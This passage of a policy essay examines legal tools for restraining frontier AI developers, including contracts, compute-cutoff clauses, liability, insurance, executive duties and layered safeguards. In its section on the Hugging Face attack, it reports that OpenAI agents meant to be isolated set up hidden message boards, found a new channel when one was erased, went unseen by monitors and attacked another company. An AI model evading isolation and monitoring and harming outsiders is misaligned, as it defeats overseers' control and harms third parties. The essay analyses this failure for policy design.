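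- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing national security work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. The case was still open in November.

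The majority held that a supplier needs no bad motive to count as a risk. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson objected that this would make a contractor a risk merely for being willing and able to enforce its contract. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the law could become a way to coerce suppliers. CCIA, a trade group, had supported Anthropic in court, but its concern is reasonable. The main cloud companies also sell to the military. If one suspended a developer's computing over a safety breach and military systems stopped working, officials could try the same argument against that company.

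Anthropic kept its word even though doing so harmed it considerably, and the department could not change the terms without Anthropic's consent. But the limits ended when the relationship did, because the department could replace Claude. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* reports that the department made an agreement with OpenAI. The dispute is also weak evidence about whether a contract can bind an unwilling developer, since Anthropic's leaders wanted these limits.

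### Stockholder agreements that restrict a board

An investor can ask for a contract that limits what the developer's board may do. Delaware law gives the board the power to manage a company unless the charter provides otherwise. In 2014 the investment bank Moelis & Company signed an agreement giving its founder, Ken Moelis, a veto over most major decisions. A pension fund that owned shares sued in 2023, and in February 2024 a Delaware judge held that much of the agreement was void. Cooley (2026) points out that the same terms would have been valid in the charter.

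Delaware's legislature responded within months. Since August 2024, section 122(18) of its corporation law has let a company promise current or future shareholders that it will not take specified actions, or will take them only with the consent of a named person or body. The company must receive something of value in return. As Saul Ewing's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Key Corporate Governance Ruling* explains, the change did not apply retroactively, so Moelis still had to appeal. In January 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled in its favour because the pension fund had sued too late. According to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Court of Chancery’s Ruling in Moelis* (2026), the court neither decided whether the original terms were valid nor addressed the substance of the new section.

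A safety-minded investor could use section 122(18) to buy shares on condition that the company agrees not to release or internally use a model that has failed a stated test until an outside body consents. The Moelis ruling may help protect such an agreement. The court compared the delay in bringing the challenge with a three-year limit, so shareholders who wait longer than that may lose the chance to challenge the agreement as a whole.

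The agreement would still have weaknesses. The investor could waive the covenant or sell its consent, so the outside body should have its own right to enforce it. A shareholder could also argue that the directors breached their fiduciary duties by signing. Most importantly, a promise under section 122(18) is unenforceable if it contradicts the charter, and founders with a majority of the votes could approve a charter amendment that cancelled it. The company should therefore promise not to propose such an amendment, and the investor should be ready to seek an injunction before the vote. A matching clause in the charter that only holders of a separate class of shares could remove would be safer still.

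### A clause that switches off the computing

OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing, so a supplier could stop a dangerous project quickly. Neither side has much reason to volunteer for this, but a regulator, a legal settlement or an insurer could require it. In plain words, the clause might read:

1. If the Verifier reports in writing that the Developer has trained, released or internally used a model in breach of the attached safety conditions, the Supplier will, within 24 hours, stop all computing for that model and for training any stronger one.
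2. The Supplier need not judge whether the report is correct and owes the Developer nothing for obeying it.
3. Service resumes when the Verifier withdraws the report, or when an arbitrator finds that there was no breach. The arbitrator must decide within 14 days.
4. Nobody may change, waive or cancel these terms without the Verifier's written consent. The Verifier may enforce them in court, and both companies accept that money would not make up for a breach.
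5. For ten years, even if this contract ends, the Developer will train and run frontier models only on computing that these terms cover, including in data centres it owns.
6. Anyone who buys either company, or takes over the Developer's models, must first accept these terms.

The Verifier would be a named outside organisation, with money in escrow for its legal costs. At Anthropic's sales rate in the third quarter of 2026, a model that brought in a third of revenue would earn about $61 million a day. Five days without the model would cost the company more than the $280 million it would gain by skipping a safety test.

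If the Verifier reported a breach and the Developer's leaders wanted to carry on, they would first ask the Supplier to amend the contract, as OpenAI and Microsoft did with the AGI clause. The fourth term prevents this unless the Verifier consents. If the Supplier ignored the report, the Verifier could seek specific performance. A judge could easily word an order to switch off a named model and check that the Supplier had complied.

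The leaders could also move to another supplier. OpenAI already had deals with Amazon and Google's cloud business when Microsoft formally permitted them in April 2026 (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*). The fifth term forbids this, and a new supplier that knowingly helped to break it could owe damages for interfering with a contract. In 1985 a Texas jury awarded the oil company Pennzoil $10.5 billion because Texaco had persuaded Getty Oil to abandon a deal it had agreed with Pennzoil. Each supplier should sign separately with the Developer, since suppliers that jointly refused to serve a customer might break competition law.

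A Developer can avoid the clause more effectively by owning its data centre. The fifth term still formally applies, but the Developer would have to shut down its own computing, and the Verifier would need a court order and a way to check compliance. If the Developer borrowed to build the centre, the loan agreement could make a reported breach an event of default. Google and Meta can pay for much of their computing from profits and may not need lenders who insist on that. Chip makers could lease their chips on similar terms, but they have little reason to do so when buyers will pay in full. The clause therefore needs to be backed by statute to bind a rich developer that owns its computing.

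Finally, the Developer could buy the Supplier, or investors could put both companies under one owner. That would recreate Google's position with DeepMind, except that the Verifier would remain outside the group and could still sue. To avoid a lawsuit, the owner would have to win over the Verifier, so the contract needs to hold the Verifier to the same conflict-of-interest rules as a licensed verifier and extend those rules to donations and job offers.

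## Liability, compulsory insurance and personal duties of executives

Most victims of an AI disaster would have no contract with the developer. Tort law, which makes people pay for harm they cause to others, would still let them sue. It is also the Trump administration's preferred instrument. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks consider existing liability law more effective than new safety rules.

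### Three grounds for making a developer pay

| Ground | What the victim must prove | How the developer could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The developer did not take reasonable care, and this caused the harm | Its precautions were as good as anyone's |
| Strict liability | The developer's dangerous activity or defective product caused the harm | Something else caused it, or the rule does not cover AI |
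| Breach of statute | The developer broke a safety law meant to prevent this kind of harm, and the breach caused it | It obeyed the law, or legislators did not want victims to sue over it |

Strict liability applies to activities that stay dangerous even when people are careful, such as blasting. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes that courts treat frontier AI development the same way. For now the law is unsettled. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that it is unclear whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share the responsibility.

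These claims arise only after somebody suffers harm, but a company can estimate its liability in advance. In the earlier example, skipping a safety test gained a developer $280 million but caused others an expected loss of $1 billion. If victims who won in court could recover all of their losses, even a 30% chance of winning would give the developer an expected liability of $300 million, so running the test would be cheaper. This incentive doesn't depend on a regulator noticing a problem or choosing the test, and, as LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) points out, the expected cost rises automatically with the risk.

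In practice victims would recover much less. American courts mostly compensate for injuries and damaged property, and seldom for lost business alone. Negligence is also hard to prove because the developer holds the evidence. A court can order the company to hand over its records, but only once a victim has got a suit under way. Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) therefore exaggerates when it calls proof of negligence an impossible burden. Ball adds that nearly all tort cases end in dismissal or settlement, so courts would be slow to establish what reasonable care in AI means.

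### When the harm exceeds what the company owns

A company cannot pay more than it has. If a company with assets *W* may cause harm *H* with probability *p*, the most it can expect to pay is

*p* × the smaller of *H* and *W*

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and its developer is worth $1 trillion. The expected harm is $50 billion, but the developer's expected liability is only $10 billion. The developer would therefore refuse to spend $20 billion on a safeguard that removed the risk, although the safeguard would save the public two and a half times its cost. The developer would also gain nothing from a measure that halved the damage to $2.5 trillion, because it would be bankrupt either way.

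The true figure for *W* is probably lower than it looks, since a developer's value is largely expected profits, which a disaster would destroy. Investors can also lower it by putting the dangerous work in a subsidiary that owns very little. The economists Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found in 1990 that small companies had multiplied in hazardous American industries as liability grew. A statute could prevent the use of subsidiaries to limit liability by making the parent company guarantee the subsidiary's debts to victims.

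### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes collecting damages before a catastrophe that a company could not pay afterward. If a model caused a small accident that could easily have been enormous, the court would add punitive damages for the risk the company had imposed on others.

In the example, the company could not pay for $4 trillion of the harm, which at a 1% chance is an expected $40 billion. If near misses are ten times as likely as the catastrophe, each would have to cost the company $400 billion to make up that amount. If they are only three times as likely, each would have to cost about $1.3 trillion, which the company could not pay either.

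Such awards would probably not survive an appeal. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's actual loss would be constitutional. An award of $400 billion for an accident that did $100 million of damage would be 4,000 times the loss. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises the same constitutional doubt and adds that juries' guesses about remote risks would give companies a very noisy signal. Weil concedes that a company might learn to prevent the small accidents without doing much about the large one. Still, even punitive damages of nine times the loss would make near misses considerably more expensive than they are now.

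### Compulsory insurance and shared funds

A company has no reason to insure against damages beyond what it could pay. A legislature can require it to buy cover anyway. The company then pays for the risk in advance through its premiums, and the insurer has a reason to inspect the company because it would have to pay claims. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites environmental evidence that such mandates can work. For example, the economist Judson Boomhower found that a Texas rule requiring oil and gas producers to post financial guarantees improved small producers' environmental record and drove many of them out of business.

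A trillion-dollar developer could not buy cover for the whole $5 trillion, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, together hold less than $1 trillion of capital. Requiring it to carry $20 billion of cover would add about $200 million a year to its costs if the 1% chance were annual, and would still leave almost all of the previously uncovered harm uninsured. For such a company, the insurer's inspections would matter more than the money. A mandate would do much more to restrain a start-up with a dangerous model and few assets.

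An article for Lawfare proposes that when one developer cannot pay all the damages it owes, all the others cover the rest in proportion to their own riskiness, measured by factors such as computing power and revenue. This would give developers a strong reason to watch one another. But five surviving companies could not pay $4 trillion either, and the careful ones might fairly object to paying for a rival they could not stop.

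AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, whose buyers put up money in advance and lose it if a defined disaster occurs. These bonds would bring in investors from outside the insurance industry. The disaster would be hard to define, since *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" even for ordinary insurance. Governments could also act as insurer of last resort and charge developers according to risk, though *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* notes that no government could pay for human extinction.

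### What insurers did in 2025 and 2026

Insurers have mostly moved away from covering AI. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability cover.

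Many other policies do not mention AI at all, which invites disputes, according to *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026). John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, thinks broad AI exclusions would create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). He is probably right, although his firm makes money by arranging cover.

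In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling cover at Lloyd's of London for losses from AI tools that perform badly, and another, AIUC, combined insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. These policies mainly suit businesses that use AI, rather than developers. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is less than a ten-thousandth of the $5 trillion in the example.

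An insurance exclusion does not reduce what a developer owes. A rich company without insurance must pay damages itself, so it keeps its incentive to be careful, but no insurer asks to see its test results.

### The nuclear precedent

American nuclear power once had a similar problem, because insurers would not cover the largest possible accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) sets out how it works today:

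1. Each plant site carries $500 million of private liability insurance.
2. If an accident costs more, the owners of all 95 covered reactors pay up to $158 million per reactor, at no more than $24.7 million a year. This layer holds about $15 billion.
3. A 5% surcharge can raise the total to about $16.3 billion.
4. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to pay more.

After a severe release of radiation, reactor owners must also give up most of their legal defences, so victims need not prove carelessness. Other property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, as some now exclude AI, but nuclear victims can claim under the nuclear scheme instead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts the cost of the first layer at about $1.5 million a year for an average site. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island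 cost the insurers about $71 million. No accident has reached the second layer, so nobody knows how smoothly it would pay.

Critics call the limit on US reactor owners' liability a subsidy. Public damage from the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which involved three reactors, has exceeded $90 billion. Liability for a similar accident in the United States would be limited to $47.8 billion, and reactor owners have no financial reason to prevent harm above that amount.

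*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends the nuclear industry's liability model for AI. Developers alone would be liable, without proof of fault, up to a cap well above what they could otherwise pay, and they would have to carry insurance. The amounts would need to be far larger than in the nuclear industry. Six developers paying at nuclear rates would raise about $1.4 billion, equal to roughly eight days of Anthropic's sales in the third quarter of 2026. To build a $50 billion pool, each of the six would have to promise more than $8 billion.

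The second layer of Price-Anderson is most worth copying, because it gives each owner a reason to care how others run their plants. After Three Mile Island, the utilities founded an institute to inspect one another, and their mutual property insurer has used the institute's ratings in setting premiums. But reactors also need a federal licence and government inspectors work at the plants, so Price-Anderson has never been the only safeguard.

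### Liability bills in the United States

Several liability bills are before Congress, with the same early January deadline as the FRONTIER Act. The oldest, by Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI as a product. It would let individuals and attorneys general sue over a defective design or a missing warning, bar contracts from unreasonably limiting the developer's liability, and let states keep stronger laws, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*. A March 2026 draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn would allow negligence and strict liability claims but displace state AI rules, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September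 draft that would impose a duty of care on developers and, like the March draft, override state AI laws.

The attack on Hugging Face prompted a narrower bill. On 1 October, Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy proposed extending the federal law against hacking to AI agents. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it (葉, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, 2026). Paul Ohm of Georgetown University told senators that hacking laws can require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026), and the bill addresses that gap. Six days later, Lori Trahan released a draft CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026).

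The Future of Life Institute's model bill for states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), goes furthest. It would impose strict liability on a developer whose frontier model killed 100 people, seriously injured 500, significantly disrupted critical infrastructure or destroyed more than $1 billion of property. The developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model had acted on its own.

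The draft does not require insurance, so a developer's assets still limit what it expects to pay. It also cancels any contract in which someone other than a frontier developer agrees to cover a frontier developer's liability. That clause is meant to protect small customers, but read literally it would cancel the developer's liability insurance too. Legislators could fix both flaws by requiring a minimum amount of cover and exempting licensed insurers from the clause.

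Opponents say strict liability would discourage innovation. LawAI gives the standard reply that a model worth more to society than it costs should still be profitable after its developer pays for the harm it causes. This reply is less convincing when most of the benefit goes to people who never pay the developer, such as patients cured by a discovery that others made with its model. Ball also notes that uncertainty about tort claims in the 1980s left vaccine makers and day-care centres unable to find affordable insurance. A cap on liability, as in the nuclear industry, makes such a shortage less likely but weakens deterrence.

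### European liability law

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove a developer's fault, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. The revised Product Liability Directive remains. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly includes software and AI systems.

A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the developer was careless. If the developer refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court order, the court presumes a defect. Contracts cannot exclude this liability, and member states can no longer cap it.

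However, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for injury, damage to private property or loss of private data. Hugging Face, as a company, could not have used it against OpenAI. The directive also does not apply to a model that a developer never puts on the market, so, like the AI Act, it is weak on internal use. National negligence laws still apply in both cases.

### Rules aimed at the executives

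If the company pays, the person who took the decision may hardly notice. Legislators have tried three ways to make an executive answer personally.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, requires a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer to certify its accounts and internal controls. Knowingly signing a false certificate can bring up to ten years in prison, or up to 20 if done wilfully. Signatories can no longer easily claim that nobody told them about problems, so they tend to ask subordinates to sign similar statements.

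Britain's senior managers regime began with banks in 2016. Regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written list of responsibilities. If the bank breaks a rule in an area a manager is responsible for, regulators can fine or ban the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament first planned to make managers prove they had taken such steps, but dropped this requirement before the regime began. Regulators fined the bank TSB £48.65 million after a failed computer migration in 2018 locked customers out of their accounts. In 2023 they fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620.

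American food and drug law goes further by allowing executives to be convicted without proof of intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse because he had the authority to prevent the violation. He was fined $250. In a later case, two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, each received three months in jail after a salmonella outbreak, although they had not known that the eggs were contaminated. Courts accept such convictions partly because the sentences are short.

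### Whether personal liability changes conduct

The best evidence comes from a study by the economists Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran of bankers in nineteenth-century New England who could lose their own money if their banks failed. New laws protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors, but only for couples who married afterwards. Banks whose managers married after the change borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more in the depression of the 1870s. These differences are unlikely to have arisen because reckless men chose to be protected, since protection depended on the wedding date.

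Evidence on modern rules is more mixed. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found that after Sarbanes-Oxley, companies manipulated their accounts less but changed their operations more to meet profit targets, for example by cutting research. An AI executive who had to certify test results might choose easier tests. Prosecutors have rarely won convictions for false certification, and a jury acquitted Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive charged with this. In a 2020 survey by Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of firms said the senior managers regime had improved behaviour, but firms have good reason to tell their regulator that its rules work.

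Indemnities and insurance weaken all these rules, although neither can spare an executive a prison sentence. Delaware lets a company reimburse an executive's legal costs, settlements and even criminal fines if the executive acted in good faith and, in a criminal case, had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. A leader who sincerely believed that a release would benefit humanity might well qualify. The company can also buy directors' and officers' insurance for liabilities that it is not allowed to reimburse. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority forbids firms to pay the fines it imposes on their managers or to claim on insurance for those fines, and this rule would be simple to copy.

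### A chief executive who expects to win the race

Suppose a chief executive believes that the first company to build a much stronger model will decide humanity's future, and that her company must be first. Its model has failed a safety test, but she wants to release it on Friday.

Damages will not deter an executive who thinks an accident is very unlikely. If she is wrong and the accident is large enough, the company will be bankrupt and perhaps no court will be left to hear the case. A prison term is more frightening, but she may expect to be too important to prosecute if her company wins the AI race. A president can also pardon federal crimes, even before a trial, but not state crimes.

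Even if the threat of a later penalty doesn't deter a chief executive, it can deter people she needs, such as her finance chief, head of safety and lenders. They may not share her beliefs, and they have their own careers and money to protect. A law could use this by forbidding a model's release until the chief executive, the head of safety and an insurer's representative had signed a certificate that it passed the tests the company promised. Each would face prison and fines for a knowingly false statement, and the company could not reimburse the fines.

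A chief executive could dismiss a head of safety who refused to approve a release and appoint someone more loyal. The refusal should therefore go to the regulator automatically and block the release for 30 days, even if the head of safety has been replaced. The chief executive might also buy cover from an insurer that her company secretly owned, so the law would have to require an independent, licensed insurer with enough capital to pay claims.

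If she released the model without the certificate, the most useful sanction would be immediate suspension from running any frontier developer, with a court hearing within days. A leader willing to accept a fine or even prison to win the race may care much more about being barred from it. But suspending her would not stop her staff from working or switch off the model, so a court would have to order both as well.

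## Combining instruments so that one failure does not disable them all

Even if a law suspends a reckless chief executive, a court must still order her model switched off, and someone must tell the court what she is doing. Any of these steps may fail because someone does not act. Redundancy means having more safeguards than should be necessary, so that others still work when one fails. It helps much less if the same event can disable them all.

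### Four safeguards with one weakness

Suppose four safeguards restrain a developer, and each fails 20% of the time. If they fail independently, all four fail together only 0.16% of the time:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016

Now suppose that one time in ten a single event disables all four, and that the rest of the time they fail independently as before. All four then fail together about 10.1% of the time:

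0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0016 = 0.1014

Adding a fifth safeguard with the same weakness would lower that figure only to 10.03%, while halving the chance of the event would lower it to about 5.2%. Two safeguards with no common weakness would fail together 4% of the time, so they would protect the public better than the four that share one.

Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In 1983, all three engines on an Eastern Air Lines jet stopped after it took off from Miami, because mechanics had left the same oil seals off each one. The crew restarted one engine and landed safely. American rules for twin-engine airliners that fly far from any airport now generally bar one mechanic from working unsupervised on both engines during the same visit.

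Nuclear regulators look for shared causes of failure in management as well as in machinery. The NRC, which regulates American reactors, explains in *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure* that after one component fails, plant owners often test its twin to show that the twin is sound. The NRC does not accept a successful test as proof, because the poor maintenance that ruined one component can still ruin the other. Similarly, the delays that OpenAI's safety committee has imposed show that it can work, but not that it would work if the executives who supply its information were determined to release a model.

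In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) apply this idea to methods for making AI systems safe, arguing that researchers should often prefer a less reliable method that fails in different circumstances from the others. Legislators could reason the same way when choosing between a fifth federal reporting duty and a modest contract clause that no federal official controls.

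### How the Hugging Face attack passed several safeguards

The psychologist James Reason compared safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in different places. An accident happens when the holes line up.

Not For Private Gain describes how several safeguards failed in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they exchanged messages on an improvised board from 12 May. A team noticed the messages that month but did not understand what they meant. Repairs in early July happened to erase the board, and the agents found another channel three days later. The monitors that read the models' reasoning were not running on these tests.

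Isolation, staff review and automatic monitoring all failed. OpenAI ran all three, and it wanted the tests to continue. It recognised the attack as its own only after Hugging Face, which had no stake in the tests, disclosed it.

### What could disable several instruments at once

| Shared cause | What it could disable | What would still work |
|---|---|---|
| One political decision | State disclosure duties, if Congress displaces them, and federal stop orders, if the Secretary of Commerce won't issue any | Contracts, special shares and ordinary liability law |
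| One source of information | A board, a verifier and a regulator that all rely on the company's summaries | Employees' reports, a supplier's usage records and complaints from victims |
| One funder | A cloud company's influence as supplier, shareholder and customer | A regulator that lives on a compulsory levy |
| One controlling founder | The board, the charter and shareholder proposals | Statutes, and contracts that an outsider can enforce |
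| One court | Charter rights, trusts and stockholder agreements, if Delaware's judges read them narrowly | Duties under another state's laws |

Some shared causes of failure are easy to miss. SB 53, as the California Legislature passed it, lets the state's Office of Emergency Services allow developers to satisfy the state's incident rules by following an equivalent federal law, even if that law doesn't require reports to be sent to California. Developers could then report only to a federal office, which might ignore a report that no other office has. The act also requires the state to accept incident reports from the public, so Hugging Face could have reported the attack itself.

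People who look independent can be financially connected. Not For Private Gain points out that the two bank chief executives who joined both OpenAI boards in July 2026 run companies that are prominent OpenAI customers.

AI tools may become another shared cause of failure. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more alike as the models improve, and that a model acting as a judge favours models that resemble it. A verifier that used a developer's own model to search the developer's records might therefore overlook the same things as the developer. Verifiers should use tools from several sources and have people check a sample by hand.

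### Making one failure activate another safeguard

A cross-trigger is a rule under which trouble with one safeguard sets off another. For example, a change to the charter could start a regulator's review, or the loss of a licence could count as a default under the computing contract.

American banking rules already include a cross-trigger for auditors. *§ 363.3 Independent public accountant*, in the federal government's online code of regulations (eCFR), requires a departing auditor to notify the federal deposit insurer, the bank's main federal regulator and any state supervisor within 15 days and explain the reasons. *§ 363.4 Filing and notice requirements*, also in the eCFR, requires the bank to send its own explanation by the same deadline. If the bank invented a reason, its former auditor might contradict it, and no single regulator could hide the matter from the others.

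Nuclear law has a cross-trigger for ownership. The eCFR's *§ 50.80 Transfer of licenses* forbids transferring a reactor licence, even indirectly through a change of control, without the NRC's written consent. The requirement has not stopped companies from seeking transfers, since the NRC's *Reactor License Transfers* counts more than 115 applications reviewed since 1999. However, according to the NRC's *License Transfers & Mergers*, the review is mostly about finances, because a sale does not usually change a plant's staff or procedures. New owners of an AI developer might change both, so a regulator would also have to check the safety team, the verifier's access and the computing contracts.

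Lenders use cross-default clauses, which treat a default on one loan as a default on another. A computing contract could similarly require the supplier to suspend service when the developer loses its licence or dismisses its verifier. But if the supplier's safety duties applied only "while the developer holds a licence", losing the licence would end them when the public most needed them.

Cross-triggers can also spread a mistake. In September 2008, cuts to the insurer AIG's credit rating triggered demands for billions of dollars in collateral that it could not provide, and the government had to rescue it. An AI developer could collapse in the same way if it lost its licence, computing and loans in one week because of a mistaken report. Triggers should depend on facts that others can check, such as a resignation or a missed deadline. Most should start a review, and those that halt a model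 should do so only briefly unless somebody confirms the danger.

### A release within 72 hours

Suppose a California developer has a nonprofit parent and a safety committee like OpenAI's. The committee refuses to approve a model. At 9 a.m. on Monday the chief executive, with the board's support, dismisses the committee and orders a release for 9 a.m. on Thursday. The table shows what a good combination of instruments could do.

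| Time | Instrument that acts | On whose information | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, 11 a.m. | A duty on dismissed committee members to report | Their own | The regulator, the attorney general and the verifier learn of the refusal |
| Monday, 9 p.m. | The licensed verifier | Test records it already holds | It reports a breach of the safety conditions |
| Tuesday, noon | A federal stop order | The members and the verifier | The release becomes illegal |
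| Tuesday, 9 p.m. | The computing-supply clause | The verifier | The supplier has switched off the model |
| Wednesday, 2 p.m. | The attorney general's request to a state court | The members' sworn statements | A judge forbids the release until a full hearing |

If the Secretary of Commerce refuses to issue the order, the supplier and the judge can still stop the release. If the developer owns its data centre, the Secretary and the judge can still stop it. But the supplier depends entirely on the verifier, and the Secretary might hesitate without it, so a slow verifier could weaken two safeguards at once. The FRONTIER Act would give the verifier up to 72 hours to refer an imminent risk, which is all the time available in this case. The supplier should also have to act on a court order, so that the members' evidence can reach it without going through the verifier.

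A determined chief executive who heard about the reports might publish the model's weights on Monday afternoon rather than wait until Thursday, and nobody could recall them. The dismissal, like a head of safety's refusal to sign, should therefore trigger a 30-day legal block on the release, before any official has read a report. The block would not physically stop her, but her engineers and suppliers would know immediately that helping her was illegal.

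In December 2026, OpenAI would face much less resistance in this situation. Its memorandum with the California Attorney General does not require advance notice of the dismissal. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but probably not the committee's members, who are directors. They could still telephone the attorney general, who would have to find a legal basis to act and persuade a judge by Wednesday. No licensed verifier or stop-order statute exists yet. Unless the federal government improvised, as it did with export controls in June, the public would depend on one state official and one judge.

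### A restructuring that takes a year

Now suppose investors want to end the nonprofit's control of the same developer and reincorporate it in Texas. They have plenty of time, and each step looks fairly ordinary.

| Month | Investors' move | Instrument that responds | On whose information | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | They make new funding conditional on a restructuring | The special share's holder demands the terms | Board papers | Within days |
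| 3 | They persuade the company to replace its verifier | The departing verifier's report starts a regulator's review | The verifier | Within 15 days |
| 5 | They propose a new charter | The attorney general's experts examine it | The nonprofit's notice | At least 21 days before the nonprofit consents |
| 7 | They try to move the models to a new Texas company | The regulator must consent, and the computing contract binds the new company | The application for consent | Before the transfer |
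| 9 | They call a shareholder vote | The special share's holder can veto the change, and other shareholders can sue | The papers for the vote | Before the change takes effect |
| 12 | They complete the move | State safety laws, with a successor clause, bind the new company | Its published framework and reports | From the first day |

In this scenario the enforcers have enough time but may not notice what is happening. Investors can prepare a deal for months and then leave the attorney general three weeks to study it. An agreement could require notice when the board first authorises negotiations. It could also treat all related steps within two years as a single transaction, so that investors can't divide a restructuring into parts that each seem too small to review.

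Another gap in OpenAI's memorandum is that it requires notice before a headquarters leaves California but does not mention reincorporation. The company could become a Texas corporation and keep its headquarters in San Francisco. If its mission, control and the nonprofit's share rights stayed the same on paper, California might get no notice. The Delaware Department of Justice should get notice of a reincorporation under its broader condition on governance changes, but it would have to act beforehand because it would lose much of its authority over the company afterwards.

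An election could also take place within a year. If a new attorney general drops the review, the special share's holder and the federal regulator can continue, unless the election replaced them too. Staggered terms make that less likely, so they are more useful against patient investors than against a chief executive in a hurry. The investors could also try to win over the nonprofit's directors, who send the notice and decide whether to consent. The verifier and the special share's holder should therefore be able to alert the attorney general without the directors' permission.

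### Objections to layered oversight

Too many vetoes can delay useful systems. Caputo concedes that extra friction takes resources away from delivering AI's benefits, and regards this as a drawback of regulation. The drawback can be large. Suppose three bodies can each veto a release, and each misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly objects to 5% of safe ones. If their errors are independent, all three would miss only 0.8% of dangerous models, but together they would block about 14% of safe ones.

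| Rule for halting a model | Dangerous models missed | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|
| One body decides alone | 20% | 5% |
| Any one of three can halt it | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must agree | 10.4% | 0.7% |

Nuclear plants face the same trade-off between false alarms and missed dangers, and many shut down automatically only when at least two sensors detect a problem. An AI law could let any one body halt a model for ten days but require two to agree on an extension. Most false alarms would then delay a model by only ten days, and most of the dangerous models would be paused for at least that long. The other instruments need not be vetoes, since a duty to report or to pay damages does not delay a developer whose model is safe.

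Layers of oversight can also blur responsibility, because each overseer may assume that another will act. This problem is serious, and adding overseers makes it worse. Each task needs one named owner, such as the person who must read a verifier's warning and answer it in writing within a day. A second overseer should check the answer without taking over the task.

Critics suspect that large companies welcome rules that smaller rivals cannot afford. OpenAI's support for the FRONTIER Act, reported in CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, is some evidence of this, but it does not prove that the rules are bad for rivals. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, estimate that only five to ten American firms build frontier systems, and propose rules that apply only to large developers. In January 2026, LawAI's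 *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* (2026) identified OpenAI as the only company publicly known to meet California's definition of a large frontier developer. Most start-ups would therefore never deal with these overseers. The burden would fall on the next company to approach the threshold, and a regulator could reduce it by phasing in the duties and paying part of the verifier's fee.

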